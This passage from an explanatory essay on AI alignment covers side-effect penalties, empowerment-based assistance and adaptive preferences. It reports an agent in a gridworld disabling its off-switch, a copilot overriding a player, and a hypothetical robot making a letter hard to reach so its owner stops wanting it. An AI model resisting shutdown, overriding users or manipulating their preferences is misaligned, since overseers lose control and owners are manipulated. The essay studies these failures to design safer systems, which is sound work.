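The scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, do nothing). If each auxiliary reward gives a value of 1 for reaching one particular state, the result is a version of relative reachability. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough. Random goals work because the same damage makes most goals harder to achieve, including a correct goal that nobody has written down yet.

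AUP's penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. In one of the five gridworlds Turner and colleagues used, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Staying on makes it better at almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch. The full method behaved well in all five gridworlds, but the version that penalised only losses failed this one. Relative reachability failed this one and the vase on the belt, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass both if it used AUP's baseline and penalised absolute changes. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether a penalty based on goals is better than one based on states.

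The off-switch also shows why the penalty has to account for more than one step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the action decides whether the agent keeps running forever or stops. The successful version compares what happens when the agent does nothing for several more steps. A version that learned without a model of the environment could not make this comparison, and it disabled the switch.

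Penalising changes in reachability can stop an agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of its auxiliary goals, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. That reward is 0.33 when λ is 0.67, and Turner and colleagues' agents never finished when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains in reachability can deter an agent from making desirable changes. A robot that repaired a jammed lift, for instance, would be penalised for every goal the repair made easier.

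*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of λ. It replaces the auxiliary values with general scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different problem, that AUP protects only the agent's own options. For example, a robot small enough to slip under a storeroom door can still get in after locking it, so AUP doesn't penalize the robot for locking the owner out.

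### Giving a person more options

Qureshi and colleagues used empowerment, an agent's influence over its own future, as a shaping potential for the robot itself, but a developer can also reward a robot for increasing a person's empowerment. The formal definition is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions A and the state S that follows it:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing A of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

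H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the bracketed term is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *AvE* with a robot that operates four doors. If only door B is open, the person can stay or go through it, which gives two outcomes, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening C raises this to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The robot can calculate this without knowing where the person wants to go.

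Their first experiment put a simulated person in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Du and colleagues compared an assistant that increased empowerment with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements, over 100 trials:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
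| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the assistant had put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. Empowerment avoided this but took nearly twice as long as correct inference.

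They then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots that could change their commands. One copilot's reward included a bonus for how widely the lander's final positions varied in ten random simulations, a substitute for empowerment that takes less computation. Successful landings rose from 17% without the bonus to 33% with it, mostly because the copilot kept the craft steadier. People also reported more control with the bonus (4.7 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of questions.

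The result depended on giving the bonus a small weight. When Du and colleagues raised the weight too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The bonus rewarded hovering because a hovering craft can still go to many more places than a landed one.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger environments. It uses contrastively learned successor features to estimate effective empowerment, which is how much influence a person's actions have under that person's actual behavior. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91.3 with the empowerment-based assistant, 39.2 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward, and 69.3 with one that moved at random. Reward inference evidently did badly in that kitchen, since it scored below random movement, so its gap with empowerment is only weak evidence that empowerment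 is better than knowing what people want.

The paper also proves that, for γ close to 1, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward that people obtain. The proof assumes that every state is reachable, and the average is over people whose wants are spread evenly across every possible reward. Real wants are far more concentrated. The paper gives the counterexample of a family that decides to have a child, which will leave them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would get in the way of that decision.

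Counting options also doesn't capture which options they are. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could destroy one thing and supply another, such as replacing the sushi with a vase, without changing empowerment. It also matters whose options are counted. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to empower one user can leave a bystander in a position where different actions all lead to the same result.

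In the most practical recent test, Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025). They took human-written programs and selected the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 for the next four tokens, the running product would be 0.9, 0.81, 0.32 and 0.16, so the assistant would learn to stop after the third token.

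In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. Training used predictability as a proxy for empowerment, so it never counted what the programmer could do next. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops early, but less direct evidence for empowerment as a goal.

### Feasible and desirable

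Decision theory has long separated what is reachable from what is wanted. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that economists treat choice as the product of constraints, beliefs and preferences, and Gilboa's introductory book *Rational Choice* (2010) has a chapter on feasibility and desirability. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, traces the principle to Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox treats its failed jumps, which are evidence about the grapes' height, as evidence about their taste.

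Expected utility multiplies the probability of an outcome by its utility, which makes sense only if people assess the two independently. If an owner has already assigned the parcel a lower utility because the parcel may not be there, the calculation counts that doubt twice.

Fioretti rejects the principle as a description of people and as a rule for them. In experiments on preference reversal, people attend mainly to the chance of winning when they choose between two bets and to the prize when they name a selling price, so they can rank the same two bets in opposite orders. He also quotes the mathematician Glenn Shafer, who held that "goals are more attractive when they are feasible." Fioretti argues that in a novel situation, people have to discover what is possible and what they want at the same time. If people judge clips as they judge bets, a reward model trained on choices between clips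 may reflect feasibility more than one trained on ratings.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, also takes its title from the fable of the fox. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to what is possible, and asks why such preferences should decide what society does. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it couldn't have them, yet a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping them from it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says that, on Elster's account, the change is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

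An adaptive preference differs from a forecast that affects a human label. An owner who prefers a step towards the parcel because it will probably lead to the parcel still wants the parcel as much as ever, and software with the right formula can remove the forecast's effect from the label. But if the owner's preference has adapted, they now want the parcel less and their label honestly reflects that, so no formula can recover from it how much they wanted the parcel before.

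Suppose a letter upstairs was once worth 12 to the owner, but the robot can't climb stairs. After a year, the owner rates the letter at 3. While the stairs are the only way up, the new rating doesn't affect what the robot does, so no test in that building will reveal the change. Then the landlord installs a lift, which puts the letter 6 steps away. Fetching it is worth 12 × 0.9⁶ = 6.38 at the old rating, more than the parcel's 4.30. At the new rating it is worth 1.59, so the robot leaves it there.

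One reason for the reward model to copy the 3 is that the rating belongs to the owner, and a developer who replaces it with a guess about what the owner "really" wants is overruling them. People are also glad to have some adapted wants, as when someone with a bad knee gives up running and comes to love swimming. But the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Elster also objects that if wants adapt without limit, whatever anybody does will satisfy them, so satisfaction can no longer guide a decision.

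Roy's (2012) review of *Rational Choice* quotes a useful test from Gilboa, under which behaviour is rational for a person if they remain comfortable with it after somebody has analysed it for them. A developer could tell the owner that their interest in the letter faded when the stairs got in the way, and ask again now that there is a lift. The owner may change their answer, though the swimmer probably won't. Ratings from before the lift are weak evidence about the letter in any case, and collecting a few new ones takes little effort.

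Copying becomes more dangerous when the agent can affect what is possible. If a robot's reward rises whenever its owner is satisfied with less, the robot can increase its reward by making the letter hard to get and waiting for the owner to lose interest. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences can succeed by shaping what people want. A penalty for lost access would lower the robot's reward as soon as it made the letter hard to get, before the owner's wants had changed.

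### An open door and a short walk

One owner wants the storeroom kept open, and another rates the dock above the parcel because the dock is closer. Both are responding to reachability. One way to tell the two cases apart is to show the owner the same parcel delivered to the same place, once after 2 steps and once after 8. An owner who prefers the shorter trip dislikes waiting, and the discount factor already accounts for the delay. Adding closeness to the parcel's reward would count the delay twice.

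Suppose a robot can deliver the same parcel at the same moment in two ways, one that leaves the owner's storeroom open and one that locks it permanently. The discount factor can't explain a preference between them, because both deliveries take equally long. Part of the owner's preference for the open storeroom may come from uncertainty about tomorrow. If there is a 20% chance that they will need something worth 10 from the storeroom, locking it reduces their expected value by 2. A planner that knew about that chance could account for this loss without a penalty for lost access, and adding the full penalty as well would count the loss twice. But some owners would want the storeroom left open even if they were certain never to use it, and the robot can learn that only from its reward.
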